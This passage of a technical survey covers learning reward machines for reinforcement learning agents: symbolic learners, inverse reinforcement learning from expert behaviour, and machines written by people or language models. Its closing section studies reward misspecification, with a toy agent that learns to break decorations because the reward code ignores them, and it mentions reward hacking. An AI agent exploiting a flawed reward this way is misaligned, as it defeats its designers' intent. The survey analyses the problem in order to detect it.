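Krug and Neider's main example is easier because each stage has its own reward. The agent earns 1 for visiting one office, 2 for then visiting another, and 10 for then returning to the start. Each reward shows exactly where an event happened, whereas in the coffee task the solver would have to infer the coffee's location from rewards at the office.

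The researchers tested LSRM on a 15 × 11 office grid, a continuous version of the same map, and a modified Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive up the right-hand hill, return to the valley, slow almost to a stop, and then drive up the left-hand hill. Both versions of LSRM reached optimal performance on the grid. In the continuous environments, they performed well but not optimally, as did agents with the correct machine. A deep Q-network that received the last 100 observations did poorly.

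On the grid, the learned machines gave the correct reward for every trajectory that could occur. In the continuous office, the learned limits of the box for the first office were off by at most about 0.002 of a cell's width. The machine would predict the wrong reward if the agent stopped in one of the thin strips between the true and learned limits, but this is so unlikely that the error had little effect on the agent's policy.

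Krug and Neider prove that LSRM eventually finds a machine that predicts every reward if the templates can express the true guards and the agent sees every sequence of observations infinitely often. The second condition can't literally hold in a continuous space, and they guarantee an optimal policy only for finite spaces.

Boxes work well for coordinates because a place is a region of the map, but they describe images poorly. A box over a 64 × 64 colour image would need 24,576 limits, and an image in which the coffee machine had moved a few pixels to the side could fall outside it.

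### Taking events from objects on the screen

DeepSynth (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) gets its events from existing computer vision software instead of learning them from rewards. An image segmentation program divides each frame of *Montezuma's Revenge* into objects. When the pixels of the player's character overlap those of the rope, the label is {rope}. DeepSynth then finds a small automaton that accepts the sequences of labels, as described earlier.

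Swapped names don't affect the algorithm, which works equally well if the objects are called obj₁ and obj₂. The researchers describe the automaton as "un-grounded" and add names only to make the diagrams readable. But DeepSynth needs the segmentation program to distinguish different objects. The game's three ladders look alike but have separate labels in the automaton, so the program must also tell them apart by position.

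For the first level, DeepSynth learned an automaton with seven states. It includes a shortcut the agent found, jumping straight to the rope without using the middle ladder. The agent has a separate neural network for each automaton state. When a new trace adds behaviour to the automaton, the agent keeps the existing networks and adds one for each new state, whereas LRM relearns its policy from scratch.

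The 2024 version of the paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues compares DeepSynth with other methods, using results averaged over five runs. An ordinary deep Q-network and LRM never scored. A hierarchical deep Q-network opened a door after 2 million steps, and two methods based on other neural networks needed 100 million and 200 million. The results table lists 300,000 for DeepSynth, in a column headed "episodes". If this figure also refers to steps, DeepSynth was about seven times as fast as the hierarchical network and several hundred times as fast as the other two.

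DeepSynth also failed to score without its bonus for entering new automaton states. The automaton therefore helped mainly by giving the agent intermediate goals for its exploration.

These automata also contain events that the task does not require. In a Minecraft-like task that needs only wood and then a crafting table, a three-state automaton would be enough, but DeepSynth learned one with six states. The automaton included the grass, iron and smith's table that the agent passed on the way, because an agent that isn't given the task can't distinguish which events before a reward were necessary.

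## Inferring the machine from an expert's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning)

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches an expert act but never sees the expert's rewards. It looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) defines this as a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal.

Many rewards pass this test. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, and adding 5 to the reward at every step of an endless task doesn't change which policy is best. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a line of work that estimates the whole set of compatible rewards and leaves the choice among them for later. When the reward depends on history, the learner must also infer what the expert keeps track of.

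### Recording what the expert does after each history

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) assumes that the expert has the true reward machine and knows its current state. The learner knows the label of every cell and an upper limit on the number of machine states. It sees where the expert is and how the expert acts.

The expert in their model maximises discounted reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying its actions. It therefore takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-term value. In their main experiments λ is 1, so an action worth 1 more than another is only about 2.7 times as likely, and the expert often acts badly. These mistakes help the learner, because a flawless expert would never break a decoration and so would never show how it behaves after breaking one.

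The learner's data take the form of a prefix tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for every cell s and every label history σ that can lead there:

π(a | s, σ) = π_expert(a | s, δ\*(u₀, σ))

Here δ\*(u₀, σ) is the machine state after reading σ. The learner can observe the left side but not the machine state on the right. Suppose the coffee task continues after a delivery and each delivery needs a fresh cup. For the cell (4,6), with coffee to the left and the office two cells down, part of the prefix tree policy is:

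| Label history | Expert's most likely step from (4,6) |
|---|---|
| blank | left |
| blank, c, blank | down |
| blank, c, blank, blank, o, blank, blank | left |

### From different actions to different states

The expert's choices depend only on the cell and the machine state. If two histories end in the same cell but the expert's action probabilities differ, the histories must have led to different machine states. The converse doesn't hold, because an expert can act identically in two different states.

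Shehab and colleagues call a pair of histories with different behaviour a negative example. They turn each negative example into a constraint for a SAT solver, which forbids the two histories from ending in the same state. They encode transitions and search for the smallest machine as in JIRP, but their formula has no variables for rewards.

The first two rows of the table form a negative example. With one state, both histories end in u₀, so there is no solution. With two states, each of the labels blank and c can lead from each state to either state, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. Four satisfy the constraint. In two, a blank never changes the state and c leads from u₀ to u₁. In the other two, every blank switches the state and c leads from u₁ back to u₁.

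An optional rule, similar to LRM's rule for repeated labels, requires that a label leading into a state also keeps the machine there. This eliminates all but the intended machine, in which c leads to u₁ and neither further visits to the coffee machine nor blanks change the state. The second and third rows require the office label o to lead from u₁ back to u₀, and the optional rule keeps the machine in u₀ if o occurs again. With this rule, two comparisons of the expert's behaviour fix all six transitions without using any rewards.

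To find the rewards, the learner assigns the expert's action probabilities to pairs of cell and machine state, then applies a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. The learner restricts the reward to depend only on the machine state and the label. This step needs the environment's transition probabilities and assumes that the expert is optimal. Finding the machine's states and transitions requires neither.

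### What a policy can determine

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if the expert's optimal behaviour would produce the same prefix tree policy under both. Even unlimited observation of the expert cannot distinguish them, so a learner can at best recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Machines that give the same reward for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards.

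Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| · k² labels rule out no further machines, where |S| is the number of environment states and k is the limit on machine states. The proof cuts out loops, much like the proof of the shorter episode bound for JIRP. For 108 cells and two machine states, the bound is 432 labels, and the number of histories that long is extremely large.

Much shorter histories often suffice, and the learner can check this by listing every solution. If all of them are the same machine with the states renamed, and the limit on states is correct, that machine is the true one up to policy equivalence. The experiments used this check:

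| Task | Environment states | History length | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 6, all renamings |
| The same patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | all renamings |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 2, both renamings |
| Stack two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | over 1,000 with four states |

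The theorem's bound for the first patrol is 256 labels. The solver took under three seconds on each task. Without the rule about repeated labels, the first patrol produced 168,341 negative examples, and preparing them for the solver took far longer.

The last task shows that a policy-equivalent machine may not need separate states for success and failure. In the true machine, completing the task gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while building the forbidden arrangement gives 0.2 once and then nothing. No action can change the reward in either final state, so the expert acts at random in both, and its behaviour gives no reason to separate them. When the researchers lowered the limit to three states, the solver found a smaller machine that fits the policy. A single state can represent both endings if the reward on entering it accounts for their difference in value. With a discount factor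 of 0.9, a reward of 10 on entry is worth as much as 1 per step forever.

### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

The learner rarely has exact action probabilities, so Shehab and colleagues also estimate them from demonstrations by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state after each history. They use confidence bounds to judge whether two sets of frequencies really differ. Some negative examples will still be wrong, so they use a MAX-SAT solver, which can leave some constraints unsatisfied.

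In a stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 solutions, and 5,000 left four. The four were the true machine and one wrong machine, each appearing twice with different state names. The wrong machine differed from the true one in a single transition, and ruling it out took a million demonstrations.

When the task included a forbidden arrangement, even a million demonstrations were not enough to identify the correct machine. A thousand had already reduced the solutions to four, again two machines with two versions each. In the incorrect machine, building the forbidden arrangement after the first stage has no effect. A history in which the expert builds it and later returns to the first arrangement would expose the error, but the expert acts at random after the violation and rarely produces such a history. The prohibition is therefore the hardest part of this task to learn from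 demonstrations, although a person might consider it the most important.

The researchers also used recordings of real mice in a labyrinth. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, because the mice had not visited most states or tried most actions. The reward calculation takes logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so the researchers raised every probability to at least 0.05. The learned reward machine implied a policy at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's policy, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random. This is only about 10% closer, so the machine is weak evidence about what the mice wanted. Allowing three machine states increased the distance slightly, to 2.71.

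### Learning the labels and choosing the histories

In their April 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues also remove the labels, so the learner compares the expert's behaviour after different sequences of cells. The SAT formula gains a variable for every combination of cell and label, and the solver finds the labels and the transitions together. The sufficient length remains |S| · k², but there are many more histories to compare because two routes with identical labels now count as separate histories.

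On the 16-cell patrol, sequences of up to nine cells produced about 414 million negative examples, or nearly 25 gigabytes of data. The researchers gave the solver a random sample of these examples and recovered both the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms. The 36 solutions differed only in how they named the machine states (six ways) and the labels (six ways).

Most of those comparisons were redundant, so the second half of the paper lets the learner choose which trajectories to extend. It starts with all solutions for short histories and then repeats these steps:

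1. Draw a sample of the candidate machines, for example 100.
2. Search at random for pairs of slightly longer trajectories that end in the same cell.
3. For each pair, count how many candidates put both trajectories in the same machine state and how many put them in different ones. The best pairs split the candidates in half.
4. Look up the expert's behaviour after the 250 best pairs, add a constraint wherever it differs, and solve again.

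If a pair splits the candidates evenly and the expert acts differently after its two members, this eliminates half of the candidates. If the expert acts the same way after both, this eliminates none, because different states can lead to the same behaviour.

In the patrol task, the learner began with 1,152 solutions for sequences of six cells. It sampled 200 candidates at a time and reached the correct set by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, while choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average. The chosen pairs produced only 292,000 negative examples and needed 0.147 gigabytes. Total running time fell from about 7,190 to 3,540 seconds, of which the initial solution took 2,350. In a warehouse task with a danger zone, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12 with samples of 100 candidates, while choosing at random made no useful progress even by length 20.

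An hour of computing is still a lot for 16 cells. The learner also needs the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it selects. In these experiments the expert was a program, so a query was just a lookup. With a human expert, somebody would have to recreate the history and watch several attempts. Reinforcement learning agents have the same difficulty with membership queries.

### Scoring whole machines against the demonstrations

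Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, estimate transitions and rewards together. For any candidate reward machine R, they calculate the optimal Q-values over pairs of environment state and machine state. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s after history σ is then

exp(α · Q(s, σ, a, R)) / Σ over a′ of exp(α · Q(s, σ, a′, R))

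where a higher α means a more careful expert. Multiplying these probabilities over all observed actions, and then by a prior that favours machines with few rewards and few changes of state, gives the machine's score.

Suppose the expert is at (4,6) without coffee, γ = 0.9, the first delivery earns a reward of 1, and α = 50, as the researchers set it. Under the true machine, stepping left has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and stepping down 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so left is about 1,000 times as likely as down. Under a machine that rewards any visit to the office, the values are 0.73 for left and 0.9 for down, so down is about 5,000 times as likely as left. A single observed step left is therefore roughly 5,000 times as likely under the true machine as under the other.

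Such extreme ratios make the search difficult, because almost every change to a fairly good machine looks much worse. Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing, which accepts many bad changes at first and fewer as a temperature parameter falls. They ran it three times per task and kept the machine with the best score.

| Task | States | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
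|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, drying off first if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak coffee for 1 or strong coffee for 2 | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because it optimised the inferred reward without copying the expert's random errors. But these scores measure performance in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, where a wrong machine can also lead to good behaviour. The learner was also given the true number of states and the possible reward values. On the coffee task, the search scored only 1,000 candidates per run, and the researchers estimate that such problems have millions, so it may have missed the best one.

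### Asking the demonstrator, or watching videos

Memarian and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use L\* to learn a task automaton from a teacher who answers membership queries about sequences of subgoals. The learner then infers a reward over pairs of environment state and automaton state. They found that inverse reinforcement learning without memory often produced agents that received no reward. Topper and colleagues object that the teacher's answers amount to reward information, which their own method does not need. But the answers can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, such as whether a forbidden event spoils the task. The approach can only distinguish success from failure, whereas the Bayesian method can learn that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak.

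*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) presents a method that works without a teacher. It applies LRM's search to optimal demonstrations, then infers rewards over pairs of observation and machine state. In OfficeWorld, the method learned to deliver coffee, mail or both, and to visit A, B, C and D in order. Two standard methods without memory failed on all four tasks, although they could learn to reach a single place.

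LRM's score measures how well a machine narrows down the next label. An agent exploring at random can reach the office after a blank label whether or not it has coffee. An efficient expert goes to the office only after fetching coffee, so a machine that tracks whether the agent has coffee predicts the next label better. The score then reflects both the expert's intentions and the layout of the environment, and doesn't show which of them made a label predictable.

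All these methods start from known events or cells. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Baert, Leroux and Simoens instead cluster images from videos of robot tasks into subgoals, which replace a hand-written event vocabulary. They point out that demonstrations typically provide only positive examples. If a robot always stacks the red block before the green one, videos of successful runs alone do not show whether the task requires that order.

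### When the expert makes mistakes

Random mistakes do limited harm if the model of the expert allows for them. They can even help by showing what the expert does after entering the office without coffee. But the model must include roughly the right amount of noise. Topper and colleagues warn that if α is too low, machines that fit the demonstrations worse can look more plausible than the true one.

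Consistent mistakes, by contrast, become part of the learned machine. Suppose an expert wrongly believes that the office wants mail with its coffee, so it always collects the mail first. At the same cell, it heads for the mail before it has collected it and for the coffee afterwards. The method of Shehab and colleagues must put these two histories in different states, so the learned machine records whether the expert has the mail. If the reward calculation finds an exact solution, it assigns values that make the detour worthwhile. A learner that sees only the expert's behaviour cannot determine whether the mail earns a reward or the expert is wrong about the task.

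An expert's forgetfulness can also add states to the learned machine. If an expert becomes more likely to forget its coffee with every step, its behaviour depends on the number of blank labels since it visited the coffee machine. Given the expert's exact action probabilities, the learner would need a separate state for each level of forgetting, although the reward depends only on whether the expert has coffee. The rule about repeated labels forbids this counting, so no machine would satisfy all the constraints.

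## Learned machines compared with machines written by people or language models

A person who understands a task can often write its reward machine directly, and a language model can often write one from a description. Learning a machine takes training steps and computing time, so it is justified only if it has some advantage over these alternatives.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Guarantee | Largest reported task |
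|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Labels and rewards | Smallest machine that fits the counterexamples | Optimal policy in the limit | Six visits in order |
| AFRAI-RL (L\*) | Labels, rewards and a way to produce chosen sequences | Task automaton | Optimal policy in the limit | Six visits in order |
| ISA | Labels, outcomes and a limit on edges | Automaton with the fewest states under that limit | Finitely many relearnings | Eight states |
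| LRM | Labels, observations and a limit on states | Machine that helps predict the next label | None for its local search | Two doors and two keys |
| DB-RPNI | Labels, observations and actions with fixed results | Reward machine and transition machine | Smallest machines if the traces are good enough | Locked room on a 25 × 25 grid |
| RegORL with patterns | Recorded episodes and a list of patterns | Probabilistic automaton | Near-optimal policy if the data cover one | T-maze with a 100-cell corridor |
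| Prob-IRM | Event probabilities and outcomes | Machine that balances fit against size | None | Four colours in order |
| SRMI | Labels, rewards and a noise bound | Machine with average rewards | Optimal policy in the limit if the noise meets a condition | Four farming stages in order |
| LSRM | Raw observations, rewards and templates | Machine with formulas on its edges | Optimal policy in the limit, in finite spaces | Mountain Car with four stages |
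| Inference from an expert | The expert's action probabilities and a limit on states | Machine that explains the expert's policy | Correct up to policy equivalence | Block stacking with 60 environment states |

The papers used different tasks, so the last column isn't a ranking, but all the tasks are small. No machine in the table needs more than about ten states, except the automata that RegORL learns, which also count steps.

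### What "as good as hand-written" can mean

When a paper reports that a learned machine is as good as a hand-written one, it usually means that agents with either machine eventually earn about the same reward. Training with the learned machine may still have taken much longer. Training graphs usually count environment steps, which leaves out the time the solver takes. In the worst run that Parac and colleagues report for Prob-IRM, the solver made training take about four times as long.

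Solver times also depend on the choice of task. Wu and colleagues timed their method on tasks where a single final action earns the reward, because one of the older methods could handle only such tasks.

Learned machines are sometimes smaller than written ones, but they can be harder to read. In Krug and Neider's finite grid, a learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every possible trajectory, because episodes end at the goal. A reader has to know that episodes end there to see that the difference is harmless. Corazza and colleagues treat two machines as equivalent if they predict the same average rewards, but this standard can be too loose for a user who worries about rare large losses.

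A machine that a person writes for the coffee task can be reused on any map with the same events, but a machine learned on one map may depend on which label sequences that map allows.

### Why final return is a weak test of structure

Krug and Neider argue that their learned machines must be close to the true ones, since agents could not otherwise have earned so much reward. They then compare the machines directly, which is much better evidence, because an agent can earn the full reward with a machine that omits part of the task. For example, if the agent has to pass the coffee machine to reach the office, it will pick up the coffee even if the learned reward machine leaves out that step.

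In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured reward and structure separately. The agents were neural networks without a reward machine. Each agent steered a hidden automaton by choosing symbols, but the environment chose a symbol at random on about half of the steps. The agent received a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

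In one task, the number of 1s had to end up even. An agent that controlled every step could always succeed by choosing 0 each time, without keeping track of the count. An agent that controls half the steps can succeed at most 75% of the time, because it can make the count even if it controls the last step and otherwise has a 50% chance. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is already 67% of the best possible rate. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, reached about 80% of the best possible rate, but the probe recovered less than half of what the same network could represent.

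Allchin also tested 103 new permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state. The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because c leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁. The agent failed the probe in 86 cases. Most of these agents also earned little reward, and high reward without knowledge of the state was rare. Return may therefore be a fair guide to structure when the environment keeps disturbing the agent. It is less informative in most of the grids used to test reward machines, because the agent controls nearly every step.

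### A learned machine that beat the correct one

Parac and colleagues included agents with a correct, hand-written machine as an upper bound on Prob-IRM's performance. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with learned machines did better than those with the hand-written machine.

Suppose an agent is on blank floor and the coffee sensor gives a false report. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to having coffee. If the office sensor later gives a false report too, the agent's estimate of the probability that the task is complete rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the combined probability of the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5, so the episode stops although the agent has delivered nothing.

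Such a pair of errors is fairly common in a long episode. On a grid with two coffee machines and one office, a confidence of 0.8 implies a false coffee report on about 0.47% of steps on blank floor and a false office report on about 0.23%. Over 500 such steps, the chance of a false coffee report followed later by a false office report is about 47%. The errors accumulate because the belief can't move back to an earlier state.

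Parac and colleagues found that probability moved towards the accepting state more slowly in the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended too early and the policy was easier to learn. This difference may not matter with perfect sensors. Two machines that agree on every label sequence the grid can produce can still react differently to the other sequences that false sensor reports create.

A machine is correct if it gives the right rewards for the true events, but its usefulness also depends on the sensors and on how the agent updates its beliefs. The learned machine's advantage came from how it handled errors, so the advantage would probably shrink or disappear with better sensors. A designer can make a correct machine more robust, so the result is no reason to prefer an incorrect one.

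*RM-VLM* takes this approach, and its machines include physical preconditions that the task description doesn't mention. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task on its own. The belief update also uses estimates of which events can occur together. In a simulated robot task of opening a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the full update, the same as with perfect labels, and 49% of the time with an update like Prob-IRM's. But a better update can't correct for every labelling error. When the robot had to close and lock the drawer and window, the success rate was 53%, compared with 97% with perfect labels.

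### Written machines that allow only one plan

A hand-written machine can also limit an agent by prescribing a single way to do a task. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CraftWorld, where an agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine written for the iron bridge gives no reward for the rope bridge, even if the agent starts beside the grass. The agent's experience cannot correct this, because the written machine generates the rewards. If the rewards came from the real task, the first rewarded rope bridge would show a learner that its machine was wrong.

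To avoid the problem, the user describes abstract actions instead of writing the machine, giving the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. Using the factory, for example, requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge. A program then finds every partial-order plan, a plan that fixes the order of two actions only where the order matters. The bridge task has two such plans, and each lets the agent collect its two materials in either order, so there are four allowed sequences of actions. The maximally permissive machine has a state for every beginning of an allowed sequence and one for the goal, nine in all. It gives a reward of −1 for every step until the goal.

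Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy with this machine is at least as good as the best policy with a machine for any single plan, because this machine still allows every route that the narrower one allows. If the user's list of actions is also adequate, meaning that the fastest solution to the task follows one of the plans, the agent can learn that solution. If the user leaves the rope bridge off the list, the machine allows no more routes than before.

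The researchers trained agents for 10 million steps on each of ten maps per task. With the permissive machine, agents typically earned more reward than with single-plan machines but took longer to converge. In one example, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem. It needed 60 steps with the permissive machine, the same as with a machine for the gem alone. With a machine for reaching the gold by rope bridge it needed 63 steps, and with one for the iron bridge it never found a solution. The permissive machine thus matched the best single plan without anyone having to know which plan was best. But the number of sequences can grow very quickly, since ten items can be collected in 10!, or about 3.6 million, different orders.

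As in the taxi task, a single event marks success, so JIRP would learn a one-state machine from the rewards, not the permissive machine. The one-state machine would give the agent no guidance on how to build a bridge.

### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes a reward machine from a task description and a picture of the environment, and a second model criticises each draft. The output includes Python code that detects the events, along with a short description of each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives a numerical encoding of this description, so it can reuse what it has learned when a similar subtask appears in another machine.

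Agents with these machines solved three difficult grid tasks that all the baselines failed, and they learned to mine a diamond in a 3D world similar to Minecraft. They also solved a new combination of familiar subtasks without further training. None of the baselines used a reward machine, so the results do not show whether the learned machines were as good as ones written by a person.

The language model's output needed human correction in some tasks. In one grid task, it left out the possibility that the agent could drop the key after picking it up. In another, it included too few intermediate rewards until a person suggested rewarding progress through doors and rooms. In the robot tasks, the initial rewards led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them. Several other tasks, including the diamond task, needed no correction.

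Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that intermediate rewards do no harm if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward and the goal reward exceeds everything the agent can collect beforehand. These conditions stop the agent from collecting small rewards forever, but they don't ensure that it takes the fastest route. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ = 0.99, and the agent can reach it in 10 steps without a bonus or in 12 steps with a bonus of 0.5 on the way. Both conditions hold, but the bonus makes the longer route better. The longer route is worth about 1.36 and the shorter one 0.90, whereas without the bonus the shorter route would be worth more. A machine written by a language model can therefore bias the agent towards one plan, just as a machine written by a person can.

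*RM-VLM* (November 2026) provides a more direct comparison. A language model wrote machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and 114 of the 120 gave the same results as an expert's machine on every label sequence. The other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the expert's list of events, all 120 matched. However, the task descriptions nearly spell out the machines, for example "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle," so the model had to translate a known rule rather than discover an unknown one, as a learner must. The researchers also trained their agents with the expert's machines, so the agents' success rates do not measure how well the generated machines work.

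### Checking a language model's advice against traces

A language model can also help a learning algorithm without writing the reward machine itself. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prompt it for an automaton that accepts every label sequence that might earn a reward. JIRP's SAT solver then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits the stored traces and gives no positive reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects.

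For the coffee task, the advice might be that the agent must get coffee before going to the office to earn a reward. This rules out the one-state reward machine that gives a reward for any visit to the office. Advice can supply this structure even when experience can't, such as when the only route to the office passes the coffee machine and no trace could reveal the mistake.

If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects, the learner discards the advice and queries the language model again, with the counterexample in the prompt. After a fixed number of these queries, it learns without advice. The agent therefore converges to an optimal policy however bad the advice is, provided episodes are long enough. The required length grows with the largest automaton the language model generates. With 108 cells, a four-state reward machine and five-state advice, the required length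 is 5,400 steps, twice the bound without advice.

Some bad advice can go undetected for a long time. If the language model wrongly adds that the agent needs mail as well, an agent that follows this advice collects the mail before every delivery and earns the reward each time. It can discover the error only if it happens to make a delivery without mail.

In two small traffic tasks, with five runs per setting, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo made learning about 30% faster than JIRP-style learning without advice. Incompatible advice could slow learning if the system did not ask for a replacement. This comparison does not show whether using a machine written entirely by the language model would have been faster still.

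### When learning is worth its cost

If somebody can state the task in a few sentences, writing the machine usually takes less work than learning it. On the eight-state gem task, ISA's solver took well over an hour on average in the runs that finished, and some runs did not finish. A person could probably write that machine faster, and a language model needs only a few calls to write it.

Learning a machine is more attractive when the rewards come from an old program, a simulator or a person's judgement and nobody has described the stages of the task. It works best when the task has few stages, the event detectors are reliable and the agent can find rewards by exploring. The effort is also easier to justify if many agents will use the machine, since the search has to succeed only once.

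When a description exists but may be incomplete, a learner that accepts advice is a sensible compromise, because it can start from the description and correct it after an unexpected reward. The user still has to check the parts of the machine that the agent's experience doesn't cover.

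## Whether a learned machine exposes a wrong reward or repeats it

A reward is misspecified if it rewards something other than what its designer wanted. Suppose the designer of the coffee task wants the agent to deliver coffee without breaking a decoration, but forgets the decorations when writing the reward code. The code gives 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 otherwise. Breaking a decoration carries no penalty and doesn't end the episode, so if one stands on the shortest route, an agent trained on this reward will learn to step on it.

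### The case that a learned machine exposes the error

Reward code can be long, and its effect may depend on variables that change elsewhere in the program. A reward machine condenses the reward into a few states and transitions that the designer can compare with the intended task. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, argue that a person can therefore check a learned automaton for misspecification. Xu and colleagues also argue that the automata learned by AFRAI-RL help a practitioner reason about what the agent is learning.

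Rewards stored in neural networks are harder to check. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found that such rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, and that existing interpretability tools often highlighted irrelevant changes. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) made rewards easier to understand by converting them into simpler equivalents before plotting them. A learner that looks for a minimal machine similarly favors a simple representation of the reward.

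In the method of Abate and colleagues, the agent moves through pairs of a cell and an automaton state, but it observes only the cell, its label and whether it earned a reward. The method treats the pairs as the unobserved states of a hidden Markov model and proceeds in three steps:

1. The Baum–Welch algorithm starts with a guess at the transition probabilities. It estimates how likely the agent was to be in each pair at each step, recalculates the probabilities from these estimates, and repeats until they stop changing. It first learns how the agent moves between cells. It then makes one copy of this map for each automaton state, adds a small probability of moving between copies, and runs again. The user sets the number of copies, which must be at least the true number of automaton states.
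2. If two transitions leave the same pair with the same label, they must lead to the same automaton state, so the method merges their targets.
3. For each label, the method tries merging all the states that the label connects. If the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded sequence correctly, the label has no effect and the method removes it.

The experiments used grids of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells and automata with three to five states. The simplest task was to get coffee and then go upstairs. Learning took from 26 seconds for the smallest grid and automaton to about 19 hours for the largest. With four states on the smallest grid, learning took about six minutes, compared with five hours for a SAT-based learner on the same episodes. No experiment included a wrong reward or a person reading an automaton, so the claim about misspecification remains untested.

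Abate and colleagues also prove that, in general, no one can verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment. In their example, as when an agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the rewards are the same whether or not the task requires both events. So a designer who finds an unexpected step in the automaton can't be sure that it comes from the reward.

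### The case that it repeats the error

If the reward code gives 1 for a delivery made after the agent has broken a decoration, any consistent machine must also give 1. JIRP's convergence theorem then guarantees a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward.

The learning loop can even undo a correction. Suppose the designer notices the omission and adds a dead-end state to the hypothesis machine, but leaves the reward code unchanged. When the agent next breaks a decoration and then delivers coffee, it receives a reward of 1, but the corrected machine predicts 0. JIRP treats this trace as a counterexample and infers a new machine that rewards the delivery. To make the correction last, the designer has to fix the code or stop the learner from replacing the machine.

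### Running the two machines side by side

Given enough traces with the faulty rewards, a learner would infer a machine with three states: u₀ (no coffee), u₁ (has coffee) and the goal. In this machine, the event ∗ leaves the state unchanged. The intended machine has a fourth state, the dead end, which it enters on ∗.

To find where the two machines differ, a program starts both in u₀ and lists the pairs of states they can reach together after one label, then after two, and so on, until the machines give different rewards for the same label. There are only 3 × 4 = 12 pairs to check.

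If no cell holds two events, the shortest distinguishing sequence has three labels, because it requires coffee (c), a broken decoration (∗) and a visit to the office (o). The search finds c, ∗, o, although ∗, c, o is just as short.

| Label | Learned machine | Reward | Intended machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | u₀ | | u₀ | |
| c | u₁ | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| ∗ | u₁ | 0 | dead end | 0 |
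| o | goal | 1 | dead end | 0 |

The comparison has exposed the error that the learner repeated. But a designer who already had the full intended machine could give it to the agent. The comparison is more useful when the designer can state only a rule, such as "no reward after a broken decoration". An automaton with one state for before a breakage and one for after can represent this rule, and the same search finds the same trace.

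### What the comparison depends on

The search works only because somebody stated what the designer wanted. Without that statement, the learned machine shows coffee followed by the office, which looks right. The method of Abate and colleagues would make the omission even harder to notice, because its third step removes ∗ from the automaton. A language model could review the machine. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues instruct one to check proposed machines for missing penalties and opportunities for reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designer did not intend). However, they also instruct it to combine all irrelevant events into a single transition, which would hide ∗ as well.

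The event ∗ must also be in the vocabulary, because without it a broken decoration has the same label as blank floor. Conflicting traces can reveal a missing event only if the reward depends on it. Here the reward ignores decorations, so nobody has a reason to add the event.

Even with ∗ in the vocabulary, a SAT solver can fill in the transitions for ∗ arbitrarily unless the agent has stepped on a decoration. In a two-state version of the learned machine, without a separate goal state, each state has two possible next states and two possible rewards for ∗, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Only one matches the code, and most of the others give a reward for breaking a decoration in at least one state. The designer might then search the code for a bug that isn't there. The agent will soon produce the missing trace if a decoration stands on its usual route, but otherwise the mistake may stay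 hidden until somebody moves a decoration there.

The machine's size matters less for the search than for a human reader. Wu and colleagues learned one machine with 218 states. Comparing it with a four-state machine would involve at most 872 pairs of states, which a computer can check easily, but hardly anyone could check a 218-state diagram by eye.

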